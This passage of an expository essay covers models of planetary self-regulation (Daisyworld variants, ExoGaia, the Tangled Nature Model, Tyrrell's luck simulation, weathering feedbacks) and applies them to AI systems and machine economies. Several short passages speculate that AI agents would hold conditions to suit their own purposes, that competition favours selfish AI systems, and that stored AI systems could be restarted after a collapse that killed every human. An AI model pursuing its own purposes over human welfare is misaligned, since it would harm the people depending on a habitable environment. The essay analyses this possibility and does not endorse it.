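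How long the advantage lasts depends on which components are present, because their combined effects set the stable state and newcomers change it. Suppose a bystander species that can live only between 47 and 53 is in the two-component system that rests at 50. Adding a third component that does best at exactly 50 and pushes the variable up at full strength moves the resting point to 53.8. The system still corrects small disturbances, but it now returns to a value that the bystander cannot survive. The newcomer is also a little worse off than it would be at 50.

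### Microbes in a flask

Dyke and Weaver's components are always present and multiply whenever conditions suit them, whereas real organisms have to evolve first and can die out. Hywel Williams and Timothy Lenton's Flask models simulate microbes in a flask with a steady flow of nutrients. A microbe's genome determines which nutrient it eats, which it excretes, and how much it warms or cools the flask as it grows. The warming or cooling is a by-product of growth and takes no extra resources from the microbe.

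Nicholson, Wilkinson and colleagues modelled a single well-mixed flask of microbes in *Multiple states of environmental regulation in well-mixed model biospheres*. No microbe has a patch of its own, so the local advantage that drives Daisyworld is missing. All the microbes grow best at a temperature of 150, in arbitrary units, and the flask would be at 100 without them. Their appetite is its maximum multiplied by exp(−(τ × d)²), where *d* is the distance from 150 and τ, in this model, measures their sensitivity to temperature.

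When the sensitivity was zero, nothing regulated the flask and its temperature wandered at random, yet the microbes survived in all 100 runs and their population grew as large as the food allowed.

When the microbes were sensitive to temperature, the flask's temperature held steady for long periods, often at one of two extremes. If the average microbe warms the flask, the temperature climbs past 150 until growth slows so much that births only just replace deaths. If the flask gets any hotter, the population shrinks and produces less heat, and the inflow cools the flask again. The temperature therefore stays near the highest value the microbes can tolerate. When the average microbe cools the flask, the reverse process keeps the temperature near the lowest value they can tolerate. Occasionally a mutant tips the average from cooling to warming or back, and the temperature jumps to the other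 extreme.

This kind of thermostat has its set point at the limit of what the microbes can tolerate, so hardier microbes produce a more extreme set point. The appetite formula implies that microbes half as sensitive to temperature will hold the flask twice as far from 150. A delicate species would therefore be better off living among other delicate microbes.

Microbes that are highly sensitive to temperature face a different risk, extinction. Microbes survived in all 100 runs at sensitivities up to 0.015, in half the runs at 0.02, and in only 9 at 0.03. At a sensitivity of 0.03, they can eat at little more than a tenth of their full rate when the flask is at its natural temperature of 100.

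### Planets that life makes or breaks

The ExoGaia model turns the flask into a planet. Nicholson, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *Gaian bottlenecks and planetary habitability maintained by evolving model biospheres*, gave each planet an atmosphere of up to eight gases, five that warm it and three that cool it. Some of the gases flow in from a source such as volcanoes, and geological reactions turn one gas into another at fixed rates. Each microbe eats one gas and excretes another. The planet's temperature, T, is steady when:

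(1 − A_I) × T = (1 − A_R) × 500

Here A_I is the share of the planet's heat that the atmosphere traps, A_R is the share of starlight that it reflects, and 500 is the energy arriving from the star. The microbes do best at 1,000, again in arbitrary units. An atmosphere that trapped half the heat and reflected no starlight would produce that value. Left alone, most of the planets keep warming until they are far too hot.

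Microbes can stop the planet from warming by consuming its atmosphere, which mostly has a warming effect. They grow best at a temperature of 1,000. Below that, a little warming helps them multiply, so they consume more gas and the planet cools again. Above it, extra heat kills some of them, so the remaining microbes consume less gas and the planet gets even hotter. The temperature therefore settles below the microbes' optimum.

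The researchers varied how many pairs of gases the geology connects, from about 10% of pairs to about 90%. At each of nine levels they generated 100 planets and seeded every planet 100 times with a single species, which makes 90,000 runs. The planets fell into five classes:

- **Extreme** planets never reach a temperature at which microbes can live.
- **Doomed** planets do reach one, but life always fails soon after it arrives.
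- **Critical** planets let life take hold, and it dies out at unpredictable times.
- **Bottleneck** planets either lose their life early or keep it to the end of the run.
- **Abiding** planets keep their life in all 100 runs.

Nicholson and colleagues tabulate the two ends of this scale, which leaves the Critical and Bottleneck planets as the remainder.

| Pairs of gases that geology connects | Extreme or Doomed | Critical or Bottleneck | Abiding |
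|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 planets | 81 | 1 |
| 50% | 39 | 30 | 31 |
| 90% | 12 | 11 | 77 |
| All nine levels (900 planets) | 237 | 358 | 305 |

Critical planets dominate where geology connects few gases. At 90% there were no late extinctions, so all 11 planets in the middle column were Bottleneck planets. The researchers consider it important that all five classes appear, but they put no weight on the exact shares, which depend on the gases they happened to choose.

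The Bottleneck class is named after a 2016 proposal by the astrobiologists Aditya Chopra and Charles Lineweaver. They argued that life on a young planet has only a short time to start regulating the climate. If it succeeds, the planet may stay habitable for billions of years; otherwise it soon becomes uninhabitable. In ExoGaia, the same planet can have either outcome, depending on which mutations arise in time.

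Another result complicates the advantage of starting in the right place. Of the 900 planets, 44 would have had a habitable temperature without life, but only one of these was Abiding and none was a Bottleneck planet. Most were Critical or Doomed. Microbes have to take gas out of the air to live, and on a planet that is already habitable this tends to push the temperature out of the habitable range. The planets that did well were mostly those that would have been too hot for the microbes to survive if the microbes had not cooled them.

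The speed of a change also matters. In *Robustness of Gaian Feedbacks to Climate Perturbations*, Alcabes, Olson and Abbot (2019) changed the energy reaching ExoGaia planets. Biospheres coped consistently with sudden changes of about 15%, but after a sudden change of about 30%, up or down, no seeding survived on any planet. When the energy rose gradually, it took an increase of about 140% to kill every seeding. On one planet, the microbes kept the temperature nearly flat during the gradual rise by reducing the warming gases, until those gases ran out. The microbes then died and the planet quickly overheated.

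### Waste that nothing eats

Many of the extinctions in ExoGaia begin when a gas builds up. A microbe benefits immediately from eating, but the gas it excretes stays in the air far longer than the microbe lives. The damage comes late and affects all the microbes equally, so selection does not act specifically against the species responsible. If a mutant starts to produce a gas that was scarce before, another species may evolve to eat the gas before it upsets the temperature, or the producer may die out. If neither happens, the whole community is at risk, including species that played no part in producing the gas.

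Nicholson and colleagues follow one Bottleneck planet on which two strongly warming gases can accumulate because no geological process removes them. In one run, microbes that eat each of the gases evolve soon after life arrives, and the planet stays habitable. In another run, nothing evolves to eat the second gas. The microbes compensate for a while by thinning the rest of the atmosphere, but the gas keeps building up until they can no longer control the temperature, and they die.

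A consumer that arrives late can also be dangerous. On one Critical planet, microbes excreted a cooling gas that neither geology nor any other microbe removed. When a mutant that could eat the gas appeared, an enormous store of it had built up. Removing it warmed the planet towards the temperature that suited the microbes best, so every species boomed at once, stripped the atmosphere of its other gases and then crashed in the cold that followed. The last of several such spikes killed everything, after life had regulated the planet's temperature for about 55,000 steps.

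This is why well-connected geology helps so much. If reactions in the rocks turn each waste gas back into food for microbes, no gas can accumulate for long, and microbes that eat one gas influence all the others in the loop. Where the loops are incomplete, living things have to close them, and their part is the least reliable because it speeds up and slows down with the temperature.

*The evolution of Gaia(s)* (Lenton, 2025) describes a related danger in the Flask models. Microbes in these models reliably evolve to recycle one another's nutrients, but now and then "rebel" organisms grow explosively on a resource the others have left unused and change the environment faster than anything can adapt. Sometimes the flask recovers with new conditions, and occasionally everything in it dies. Recycling gives some protection because it leaves little food for rebels to grow on.

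In ExoGaia, a consumer for any gas can evolve fairly easily. The model has 256 possible genomes and eight gases, so each gas is food for about 32 genomes, and one of these is usually only a few mutations away. But nobody takes industrial waste unless they have a use for it. Cement makers buy slag from blast furnaces because it can replace some of their cement. Fluorinated "forever chemicals" have built up in water and soil for decades, partly because hardly anything can live on them. New industries run by machines would presumably produce both kinds of waste, and competition among the machines would clear up only the wastes that were useful to one of them or got in their way.

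### What carries over to machines

The numbers in these models cannot be applied outside them, because the temperatures and time steps do not correspond to anything measurable. ExoGaia also deliberately leaves out geological processes that respond to temperature, some of which help to steady the real Earth. Lenton, who helped to build several of the models, says they are not proof that the mechanisms work in nature. The models are still counterexamples to the claim that competitors with no stake in regulation could never produce it. They are also counterexamples to the claim that regulation must be good for everyone living under it, since the microbes in the flask hold conditions near the limit of what they can tolerate.

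For machines, the assumptions behind Dyke and Weaver's result matter more than the result itself. The result depends on every component having a limited tolerance, so that its effect on the variable weakens when the variable moves too far in either direction. A machine that runs equally well at any level of oxygen has no such limits. Any effect it has on oxygen occurs at a constant rate, so in their equation that effect belongs with the outside pressure, P, rather than with the components' response, F. Adding such machines would therefore add pressure without adding regulators, and as the pressure grows the stable states disappear.

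The number of stable states also depends on diversity. It stops growing only when there are about 100 distinct components for one variable, 10,000 for two and a million for three. A million copies of a machine that respond alike and have the same effect would count as one component, but one AI system running a smelter, a farm and a computing centre would count as three, because the activities are what affect the environment. Whether an economy of machines would be varied enough is an open question. The model's fixed traits may not be a serious weakness, because McDonald-Gibson and colleagues still found regulation when they let both preferences and effects mutate.

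The assumption that effects are equally likely to push a variable in either direction fits industry worst. Every working machine gives off more heat than it absorbs. A population whose members all push in the same direction is less like Dyke and Weaver's random population than like the flask in its hot state, where growth stops only when the heat stops it. If machines ever became numerous enough to warm their surroundings this way, and nothing else intervened, the temperature would rise to the limit of what they could tolerate, regardless of what humans could tolerate.

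Simulated microbes cannot anticipate changes in their environment, but AI agents might. They could notice a gas accumulating, or calculate that a stable state was about to end, and act long before their own growth suffered, which might make the correction gentler. But the agents would still maintain the conditions that suited their own purposes.

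## Can selection favour regulation when there is only one Earth?

Animals regulate their bodies well because natural selection acted on many individuals. Those whose temperature drifted too far left fewer young than those that held it steady, and over many generations good regulators became the most common. In the flask and planet models, whether a variable stays steady depends on which organisms are present. Doolittle and Dawkins, early critics of the Gaia hypothesis, asked what could have improved a planet's regulation as selection improved an animal's.

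### A population of one

Doolittle later recalled that Lovelock's popular book on Gaia "both delighted and infuriated" him, because it seemed to present the planet's steadiness as a product of natural selection. The New York Review of Books rejected his review of the book. With Margulis's help, he published the review in CoEvolution Quarterly in 1981, where she and Lovelock replied.

Natural selection needs individuals that differ from one another, differences that affect survival and reproduction, and offspring that inherit those differences. *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* (Hermida and Okasha, 2025) points out that Earth's biosphere appears to have none of these, since it has no rivals and no offspring. Dawkins argued in 1982 that for selection to have produced a self-regulating Earth, the universe "would have to be full of dead planets" whose regulation had failed, and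 the successful planets would have to spread copies of their life to new ones (quoted in *Planetary cybernetics timeline*). Biologists were already suspicious of explanations that appeal to the good of a group, and *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?* (Arthur and Wilkinson, 2026) recounts that Gaia looked even worse to them because there was only one group.

Selection acts on the organisms inside the biosphere, but that doesn't explain why the biosphere as a whole would be regulated. Hermida and Okasha give the example of an earthworm, whose burrows let air into the soil and so allow more kinds of plants to grow, but selection favours burrowing because it benefits the worm. Boyle (2025), in *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis*, argues more generally that there is no reason in advance to expect selection within populations to favour traits that keep a planet habitable.

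The critics did not deny that feedbacks exist. Doolittle accepted some of the feedbacks Lovelock described, but doubted that they were "anything but accidental". Lovelock (2003) eventually agreed with his critics that selection acts on organisms, not on the biosphere. Replies to the objection therefore propose some other process that would make stable arrangements more likely over time.

### Selection by survival

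Doolittle himself offers one reply in *Darwinizing Gaia* (2025). He still holds that Gaia does not reproduce, but argues that the hypothesis would make sense to Darwinians if natural selection included differences in persistence as well as in reproduction. Such selection by survival could act on many inhabited planets that never reproduce or compete. Some would have feedbacks that help life last, and others would not. After a few billion years, most of the surviving biospheres would have these feedbacks, because the others would have died.

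Arthur and Nicholson (2024), in *Does Gaia Play Dice?*, reduce the idea to a game. A player rolls a large number of ten-sided dice once each and leaves each die on the table for as many steps as the number it shows. The ones leave after the first step, the twos after the second, and so on, so the average number at step *t* is (10 + *t*)/2. This average rises from 5.5 at the first step to 10 at the tenth, although no die changes.

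Hermida and Okasha accept selection by survival as a genuine kind of selection where there is a population of planets, but they deny that it explains why Earth is habitable. They borrow an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober. A school class may be unusually musical because every child had lessons, or because the school admitted only children who passed a music exam. The exam explains why the class contains these children and not others, but it didn't make any of them musical. Similarly, selection by survival explains why some planets remain in the population and others don't, but it doesn't make any of them habitable.

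### Sequential selection

A single system can also go through many trials one after another. In the late 1940s the British cyberneticist Ross Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, that controlled several variables. Whenever one of them left its permitted range, the machine rewired itself at random until it reached an arrangement that held. Lenton and others suggest that life on Earth has worked in a similar way, through what is called sequential selection. Some new organism upsets the environment, populations crash, and the effect fades because few of the organisms causing it are left. Life then recovers in a new arrangement. Good arrangements last longer than bad ones, so the planet is in a good one most of the time.

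In the dice version, a player rolls a ten-sided die repeatedly, and each number stays showing for that many steps. Someone who looks at a random moment will see 7 on average, not 5.5, because high numbers stay showing for longer. Later rolls are no more likely to be high than earlier ones, so the process reaches stable states without any improvement from earlier failures.

The dice game also has no roll that ends the game. In *Persistence selection between simulated biogeochemical cycle variants for their distinct effects*, Boyle, Moody and colleagues (2025) object that sequential selection assumes no collapse makes the planet permanently uninhabitable. They call this assumption debatable, since whether a planet can avoid that fate is much of what the Gaia hypothesis was meant to explain.

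### Collapses that leave something behind

Rudy Arthur, a computer scientist, and Arwen Nicholson, an astrophysicist who also worked on the ExoGaia model, think that sequential selection improves if some species survive each collapse. In another of their dice games, the die gains a face each time it lands on its highest number. The extra faces stand for species that arose in a stable period and lived on in small numbers after it ended. The average number showing after *t* steps is now:

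(2 × ∛(6*t*) + 1) / 3

That comes to about 12 after a thousand steps and about 120 after a million. The improvement never stops, but a tenfold gain takes a thousand times as long because a better roll means a longer wait before the next one.

Arthur and Nicholson call the corresponding idea about planets "entropic" Gaia. Entropy here measures how many different combinations of organisms would produce the same overall conditions. A gas molecule bouncing through a row of connected boxes, each larger than the last, soon leaves a small box but takes much longer to leave a large one. It will probably end up in a large box, although nothing pushes it there. They expect diverse, populous biospheres to correspond to the large boxes.

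### The Tangled Nature Model

Their evidence comes from the Tangled Nature Model, which the physicist Kim Christensen and colleagues introduced in 2002 to study how species evolve together. Unlike the organisms in the flask models, its species help and harm one another directly. In *An Entropic Model of Gaia*, Arthur and Nicholson (2017) added the species' effects on the environment and found that the simulated world tended to support more life with these effects than without them.

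The fullest account is Arthur and Nicholson (2019), in *Selection Principles for Gaia*. Each species has a genome of 20 binary digits, which allows about a million species. Leaving out a tiny term that prevents runaway growth, the fitness of species *i* is:

fᵢ = Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ nⱼ − Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ Nⱼ − μN

Jᵢⱼ is the direct effect of species *j* on species *i*, and nⱼ is the share of all individuals that belong to species *j*. Kᵢⱼ is the harm that *j* does to *i* through the environment, with a negative value meaning a benefit, and Nⱼ is the number of individuals in *j*. N is the total population, and μ, set at 0.1, measures how much crowding harms every individual. The computer draws the J and K values at random, with help and harm equally likely, and sets three-quarters of the J values to zero.

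At each step the program picks an individual and lets it reproduce with probability 1/(1 + e^(−f)). Each digit of the copied genome has a 1% chance of flipping, which may create a new species. The program then picks another individual and kills it with probability 0.2.

Before long a few abundant species that benefit one another make up a "core", surrounded by a "cloud" of rare ones. Crowding affects every species equally, so a mutant can spread quickly only if it gains more from the community than the existing members do on average. Most mutants fail. When one succeeds, its growth shrinks the core, and the mutant loses the species it depended on. For a while nothing dominates, until a new core forms from the species that are left, usually the combination that grows fastest. The researchers call this upheaval a quake.

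Arthur and Nicholson ran 1,000 histories, each starting with 500 individuals of one species. On average, population and diversity rose with the logarithm of time, and quakes became rarer. Larger populations supported a larger cloud of rare species, so each new core could form from more candidates. In experiments without mutation, runs that began with more species ended with larger populations, which supports this explanation.

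The result for the environment was weaker. Species' effects on it were helpful on average throughout, but did not appear to improve over time. The main increase was in the benefit that species gave one another directly.

A later version of the model comes closer to the kind of regulation seen in Daisyworld. Arthur and Nicholson (2023), in *A Gaian Habitable Zone*, gave every species the same preferred temperature, 100 in arbitrary units, and a random warming or cooling effect. On worlds that would be at 105 without life, species initially interacted at only 14% of full strength. After 100,000 generations, about 9% of those worlds had lost all life, compared with 3% of worlds that started at 100. Among the survivors, the share at 100 or below kept rising as communities that cooled the planet replaced those that heated it. Too few worlds died for the loss of badly regulated ones to explain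 this shift on its own.

So regulation can become more likely on a single planet without competition between planets. Hermida and Okasha still object to calling the process Darwinian, because it explains how one planet changed, not how a population did. Arthur and Wilkinson reply that the name is irrelevant, and for anyone living on the planet they are surely right. It matters more that the species in the core all do best at the same temperature. The model's temperature drifts towards that value because they share it, and a species outside the core that needed 95 would not benefit.

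### One planet with many regions

A single planet can also contain a population of environments for selection to act on. Lenton describes a version of the Flask model in which several flasks exchange some of their fluid. Communities that improve their own flask grow denser, so more of their members flow into neighbouring flasks, and they displace communities that spoil theirs. Regulation was best, and extinction least likely, when the flasks mixed at a moderate rate. With too much mixing, the environments are no longer separate enough for selection to act between them.

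This reply works for a lake or a region's soil, but not for a well-mixed gas such as carbon dioxide.

### Stronger after a disaster?

If collapses help a biosphere to find better arrangements, a disaster from outside might help too. Arthur, Nicholson and Mayne (2024), in *What doesn't kill Gaia makes her stronger*, tested this in 1,000 pairs of Tangled Nature runs. Each world ran normally for 10,000 generations. In one run of each pair, they then raised μ, the penalty for crowding, from 0.1 to 0.4 for 10,000 generations, which at first cut the population to about a quarter of its size. They then restored the old value for another 30,000 generations. They meant the higher penalty to represent something like a global glaciation, when life retreats to a refuge such as a strip of open ocean.

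More worlds died out with the disturbance than without it, and harsher disturbances wiped out even more. But the worlds that survived ended with larger populations than the same worlds had without a disturbance. The gain was largest at a μ of about 0.4. Population grows so slowly in this model that Arthur and colleagues equate a 5% increase with many thousands of generations of ordinary growth.

This happens because the populations are small. A core species of 400 individuals fluctuates by roughly 4% from one generation to the next, and one of 100 by roughly 9%. In a shrunken world, these fluctuations sometimes weaken the core enough for a newcomer to establish itself, causing extra quakes. These quakes can move the world into arrangements it would not otherwise have reached. Many of them are fatal, and worlds that end up in a poor arrangement are more likely to die later, so good outcomes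 are over-represented among the survivors.

The researchers varied the disaster in several ways:

- **Length.** A disturbance of 1,000 generations had less effect than one of 10,000 at the same severity. Doubling its μ to 0.8 made the effects roughly equal.
- **Repetition.** At a μ of 0.2, a second disturbance added to the gain. At 0.4 it added no further gain and killed more worlds.
- **Refuges.** The researchers compared one refuge at a μ of 0.4 with four separate refuges at 1.6, which gives about the same total room. Four small refuges led to more extinctions and a larger gain among the survivors.

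Only the surviving worlds are "stronger". If they gain 5%, the average over all worlds, counting dead ones as zero, still falls when the disturbance kills more than about one in twenty of the worlds that would otherwise have lived. Nothing guarantees that a planet about to undergo the disaster will be among the survivors.

Nathan Mayne, who co-wrote the study, told Eos (2024) that the model is abstract and meant to reveal general principles. In the same article, the astrobiologist Charles Lineweaver cautioned that real biology is "more complicated and more subtle than the models". Ward was also unpersuaded because he thinks life itself has caused much of the mass death in Earth's past.

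### The argument from luck

Suppose that one planet in a million stays habitable for billions of years, and does so by luck. Among a billion planets, a thousand would stay habitable. If observers evolved on all thousand, they would all look back on an unbroken record of habitability and might conclude that something must have protected their planet. The other planets would have no observers to report a different history. This effect is called observer selection, or the weak anthropic principle. It makes Earth's long record weaker evidence of good regulation than it seems, because nobody could have observed anything else.

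Earth scientists seldom discuss whether chance helped keep Earth habitable. Toby Tyrrell, an Earth scientist at the University of Southampton, recalled in *The Role of Chance in Earth Staying Habitable* that colleagues at a meeting "shot down" his suggestion that it might have. He then built a simulation, which he reported in *Chance played a role in determining whether Earth stayed habitable* (2020).

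Tyrrell's planets have one variable, surface temperature, and are habitable between −10 and 60 °C. The temperature changes at the rate:

dT/dt = f(T) + φ × t

Here f(T) is the combined effect of all the planet's feedbacks at temperature T. For each planet, the simulation takes 2 to 20 evenly spaced temperatures, assigns each a random rate of warming or cooling, and joins the points with straight lines. Some planets end up with stable temperatures and others with runaway heating or cooling. The second term, φ × t, is a slow trend, such as warming from a brightening star. Asteroids, eruptions and other shocks strike at random. On average, a planet that lasts the full three billion years goes through about 12,000 shocks of around 2 °C, 220 of around 8 °C and two or three of around 32 °C.

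Before the main experiment, Tyrrell tested two planets of his own design 1,000 times each, with mild shocks and no slow trend. The planet with no feedbacks never stayed habitable, while the one with a strong pull towards the middle of the habitable range always did. Luck alone was therefore not enough to keep a planet habitable, and with good enough feedbacks the outcome did not depend on luck.

He then generated 100,000 random planets and ran each of them 100 times, with a new starting temperature and new shocks every time.

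| Outcome over three billion years | Result |
|---|---|
| Planets habitable in at least one of 100 runs | 8,710 |
| Planets habitable in all 100 runs | 1 |
| Share of all 10 million runs that succeeded | 1.45% |
| Chance that a planet that succeeded once would succeed in a second run | 39% |

Both feedbacks and luck affected which planets succeeded. A planet that had succeeded once was about 27 times as likely to succeed in another run as a planet picked at random, so the survivors tended to have better feedbacks. Yet most of them would have failed in a rerun. Tyrrell concludes that Earth's success was probably not inevitable.

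The percentages are not estimates for real planets. When Tyrrell changed the assumptions in 37 ways, the overall success rate varied greatly, although both luck and feedbacks mattered in every version. His feedbacks also have no built-in bias towards stability, while real planets radiate more heat as they warm, which stabilises their temperature. Nothing in the model evolves, so it cannot be used to test whether a biosphere gets better at regulation, as entropic Gaia predicts.

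We cannot easily answer this question from one planet's history. Hermida and Okasha compare that history to a single coin toss that lands heads, which can't show whether the coin is biased. Lenton proposes a test that uses more of the record. If biospheres tend to become more stable, upheavals caused by life should become rarer over time; otherwise, they should be spread evenly. He finds the last 540 million years broadly consistent with the first pattern, but admits that it is often hard to tell whether life caused an upheaval. Signs of life on many other planets would provide a better sample.

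Whether Earth stays habitable matters more to people than why it has been habitable so far. Because of observer selection, we would find a habitable past however unlikely it was, so that past doesn't guarantee that Earth will stay habitable through the next disturbance.

### Who comes through a collapse

All three replies explain how a system comes to last, but none gives a reason to expect that any particular member of it will. In the disturbance study, Arthur and colleagues counted the mutations separating each world's core species before the disaster from those at the end. They found more in the disturbed worlds than in the undisturbed ones, so the richer worlds were also the ones whose core species had changed most. Several Gaia researchers likewise wrote in a 2018 article on Resilience that, however well Earth regulates itself, nothing suggests that it favours any particular species,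 including humans.

Sequential selection also fails the fourth condition for spontaneous protection, which is that the correction comes before people suffer serious harm. A bad arrangement ends because the organisms in it die in large numbers, so the harm is part of the correction.

Arthur and Nicholson say their version needs ordinary natural selection among the members, occasional resets, and a store of diversity that survives the resets. Microbes are well equipped for this because many can lie dormant, and researchers have found viable cells thousands to millions of years old. Humans have no dormant stage, and a refuge for one species may be deadly to another. A refuge for people would have to keep air, water, food and temperature all within the range humans need for as long as the collapse lasted.

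Repeated trials are also dangerous for anyone who has to survive all of them. If humanity had a 90% chance of surviving each collapse, its chance of surviving ten would be about 35%.

### Selection among AI systems

The objection about a population of one doesn't apply to AI systems themselves. Lenton describes general conditions for selection that require neither reproduction nor biology. There must be a population of things that differ, their differences must affect how common each kind becomes, and they must keep their properties for long enough to matter. AI systems easily meet these conditions. Companies run many copies of a model, which behave alike because they share the same files, and successful designs carry over into later versions.

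But this selection is among machines, not planets, so the original difficulty remains. A company picks the system that does its work well and cheaply. That choice doesn't depend on whether the system's activities also steady the climate, just as an earthworm's success doesn't depend on the plants around it. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks expects competition to favour AI systems with selfish traits.

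People and firms now do much of the selecting among AI systems, which is closer to breeding cattle than to natural selection. Breeders can select for anything they can measure. Customers or governments could deliberately protect the air by rejecting systems that pollute, and they would have a reason to because they breathe it too. If AI agents took over the selecting, they would favour clean air only as far as it served their own purposes.

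Variation is also much faster. A developer can change a design in an afternoon, without the small random steps that mutants take in Tangled Nature. This allows more trials, which sequential selection needs, but they test how each system performs its task over weeks or months. If a waste product takes fifty years to do damage, dozens of later versions will have replaced the system that released it before selection can act against it. The microbes in ExoGaia had the same problem with gases that outlasted them.

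Copying can make recovery from a collapse harder or easier. A population that consists of copies of a few systems has little diversity, and one flaw can disable all the copies at once. But stored files can preserve AI systems through a collapse, much as dormancy preserves microbes through harsh conditions. If the files and enough working hardware survived, someone or something could restart the systems years later, even if the conditions in between had killed every human.

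## Was it life that kept Earth habitable?

Daisyworld, ExoGaia and the Tangled Nature Model are attempts to explain how organisms could regulate a planet. How much organisms helped regulate Earth depends on how much of its stability came from another thermostat, one that would work without life.

### Rock, rain and volcanoes

Most Earth scientists think the planet escaped freezing under the dim young Sun because its air held far more carbon dioxide than it does now, and that the gas declined as the Sun brightened. In 1981 James Walker, Paul Hays and James Kasting proposed a mechanism that would make the decline keep pace with the Sun. Geologists call it the silicate weathering feedback. It depends on a loop that carbon travels around:

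1. Volcanoes release carbon dioxide, at present about 90 million tonnes of carbon a year.
2. Some of the gas dissolves in rain and forms a weak acid.
3. The acid slowly dissolves silicate minerals, which make up about 90% of Earth's crust. Rivers carry the dissolved calcium and carbon to the sea.
4. In the sea, calcium and carbon combine to form limestone. Half of the carbon that the acid took from the air escapes back into it at this stage, and half stays in the rock.
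5. Moving plates drag some of the limestone into the hot mantle, and volcanoes return its carbon to the air.

With calcium silicate standing for many different minerals, the weathering and the limestone together amount to one reaction:

CaSiO₃ + CO₂ → CaCO₃ + SiO₂

Rocks dissolve faster in a warm, wet climate. If the planet warms, this weathering removes carbon dioxide faster than volcanoes supply it, and the planet cools. If it gets too cold, weathering slows and carbon dioxide builds up until the climate warms again. The set point is the temperature at which removal matches supply. More active volcanoes would raise it, and a new mountain range would lower it by exposing fresh rock.

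The silicate weathering loop is slow. Colbourn (2011) modelled the recovery from a release of carbon dioxide and separated it into overlapping stages. Silicate weathering had an e-folding time of about 110,000 years, so the excess left for it to remove shrinks to 37% in that time. Other estimates are two or three times as long. Even at Colbourn's rate, silicate weathering would remove only about 0.05% of its share in the first fifty years. Limestone on land dissolves more readily, with an e-folding time of about 8,000 years, but it cannot complete the recovery.

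Past temperatures suggest that something stabilises the climate at roughly this pace. Arnscheidt and Rothman (2022), in *Presence or absence of stabilizing Earth system feedbacks on different time scales*, measured how much the global temperature typically fluctuated over intervals of different lengths, using what MIT News describes as a 66-million-year record. Without stabilising feedback, temperature should fluctuate more over longer intervals, but between 4,000 and 400,000 years it did not. Over longer intervals the fluctuations grew again and showed no sign of damping, so Arnscheidt and Rothman, like Tyrrell, think chance may have helped keep Earth habitable. We can't tell from temperatures alone whether the stabiliser was rock or life.

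### An Earth without life

Testing strong Gaia, the claim that life makes Earth significantly more stable, requires a lifeless planet for comparison. *A whole-planet model of the Earth without life for terrestrial exoplanet studies* (Gilbert-Janizek, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) simulates a lifeless Earth from an age of 50 million years to 5 billion years. The model links the core, mantle, crust, ocean and climate, with water and carbon dioxide moving between them. Its atmosphere has a constant amount of nitrogen and no oxygen or methane.

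In the model, sunlight rose 45% by the planet's present age, from 943 to 1,370 watts per square metre. The average surface temperature stayed between 12 and 24 °C because carbon dioxide built up early on and then fell as weathering became more efficient. The researchers compared 19 properties of the model at 4.5 billion years, from surface temperature to the radius of the inner core, with measurements of the pre-industrial Earth. Seventeen were within the measurement errors, and the other two, the ocean's acidity and its dissolved carbon dioxide, were slightly outside.

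The model's match with the present is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers adjusted 16 properties of the interior until the model fitted and tuned the clouds to give today's temperature. The cloud tuning left the model with 8% cloud cover, when the real figure is about 67%. But they didn't fit the temperatures of the preceding four billion years to measurements, and the steadiness of those temperatures is the evidence against strong Gaia.

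Some of the model's other assumptions favour a stable result. It assumes that plate tectonics operates throughout, although geologists disagree about when it began. It also assumes that limestone forms readily without shell-making organisms. In laboratories, limestone forms hundreds to hundreds of thousands of times more slowly without them, though thick beds on the ancient sea floor show that it can form this way. The model planet faces only slow changes, with no asteroid strikes, and the model can't simulate how a planet enters or leaves a global freeze.

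The most problematic assumption is the rate of weathering, which Gilbert-Janizek and colleagues took from the living Earth. Field estimates of how much organisms speed up weathering differ by a factor of nearly 100, and there is no lifeless site to check them against. A truly lifeless planet might have settled at quite a different temperature.

So the model shows that chemistry could have kept Earth's water liquid, not that it would have produced today's climate. This does not undermine weak Gaia, because life's influence can be stabilising even where chemistry would have been enough. "Habitable" here means only that there is liquid water. The simulated planet has a pleasant temperature, but people could not breathe its air.

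### The case for life

A defender of Gaia can begin with those borrowed weathering rates, because life speeds up weathering. Roots and fungi split rock and release acids, and soil organisms breathe out carbon dioxide, which makes the water in soil more acidic than rain. David Schwartzman and Tyler Volk calculated in 1989 that without life, Earth would be about 15 °C warmer if life now speeds up weathering tenfold, and about 30 °C warmer if it does so a hundredfold. Warming of 30 °C would bring the average temperature to about 45 °C, and people could not survive over most of the planet.

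That would make life responsible for a climate that suits us, but not necessarily for a steady one. If organisms made weathering ten times faster in every climate, the Earth would settle at a lower temperature, but that temperature would be no steadier. To improve regulation, their effect has to grow when there is too much carbon dioxide. *Enhanced carbonate and silicate weathering accelerates recovery from fossil fuel CO2 perturbations* (Lenton and Britton, 2006) describes how extra carbon dioxide could make plants more productive, so that they weather rocks faster and the carbon dioxide is removed sooner. This would work as long as heat or drought did not kill the plants.

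Life may also have warmed the planet when the Sun was dim. The lifeless model is several degrees colder than some estimates from rocks 3.4 billion years old, and Gilbert-Janizek and colleagues suggest methane from microbes as a likely reason. In some models, that methane adds 5 to 10 °C of warming. If this is right, organisms heated Earth under a faint Sun and cooled it under a brighter one, as a regulator would. A sceptic can answer that the microbes made methane to get energy, whatever the temperature, and that two effects that happened to help don't constitute a feedback.

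Oxygen is stronger evidence than temperature that life kept Earth habitable. Plants and plankton release oxygen as they grow, and decay uses up nearly all of it. The rest stays in the air because mud buries some organic carbon before it can decay. If burial stopped, reactions with exposed rock would consume all the oxygen in a few million years. Yet for more than 300 million years, oxygen's share of the air has stayed between roughly 15% and 35%. At 15%, people at sea level would breathe about as easily as they do now at 2,700 metres.

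At least two loops help explain this, and both depend on living things. When oxygen falls, mud on the sea floor releases phosphorus, a nutrient that every organism needs. Plankton multiply, more organic carbon sinks into the mud, and oxygen recovers. When oxygen rises, wildfires become more frequent. In 2000 Lenton and Andrew Watson, Lovelock's co-author on Daisyworld, modelled how fires could thin the vegetation, so that plants free less phosphorus from rocks, plankton bury less carbon, and oxygen falls. No lifeless process could do the same job, and none of the organisms involved gains anything from steady oxygen levels.

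Microbes may also help to stabilise the climate. In oxygen-poor seas, they produce sulphide that combines with iron to form pyrite. In *Climate stabilization by alkalinity production from pyrite burial during oceanic anoxia*, Fakhraee, Bauer and colleagues (2025) calculate that burying this pyrite could add 5 to 46 trillion moles of alkalinity to the ocean each year. Alkalinity is the capacity to neutralise acid, and water with more of it can hold more carbon dioxide. Since warm oceans tend to lose oxygen, the process could remove carbon dioxide from the air when the planet is too hot.

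### When the correction goes too far

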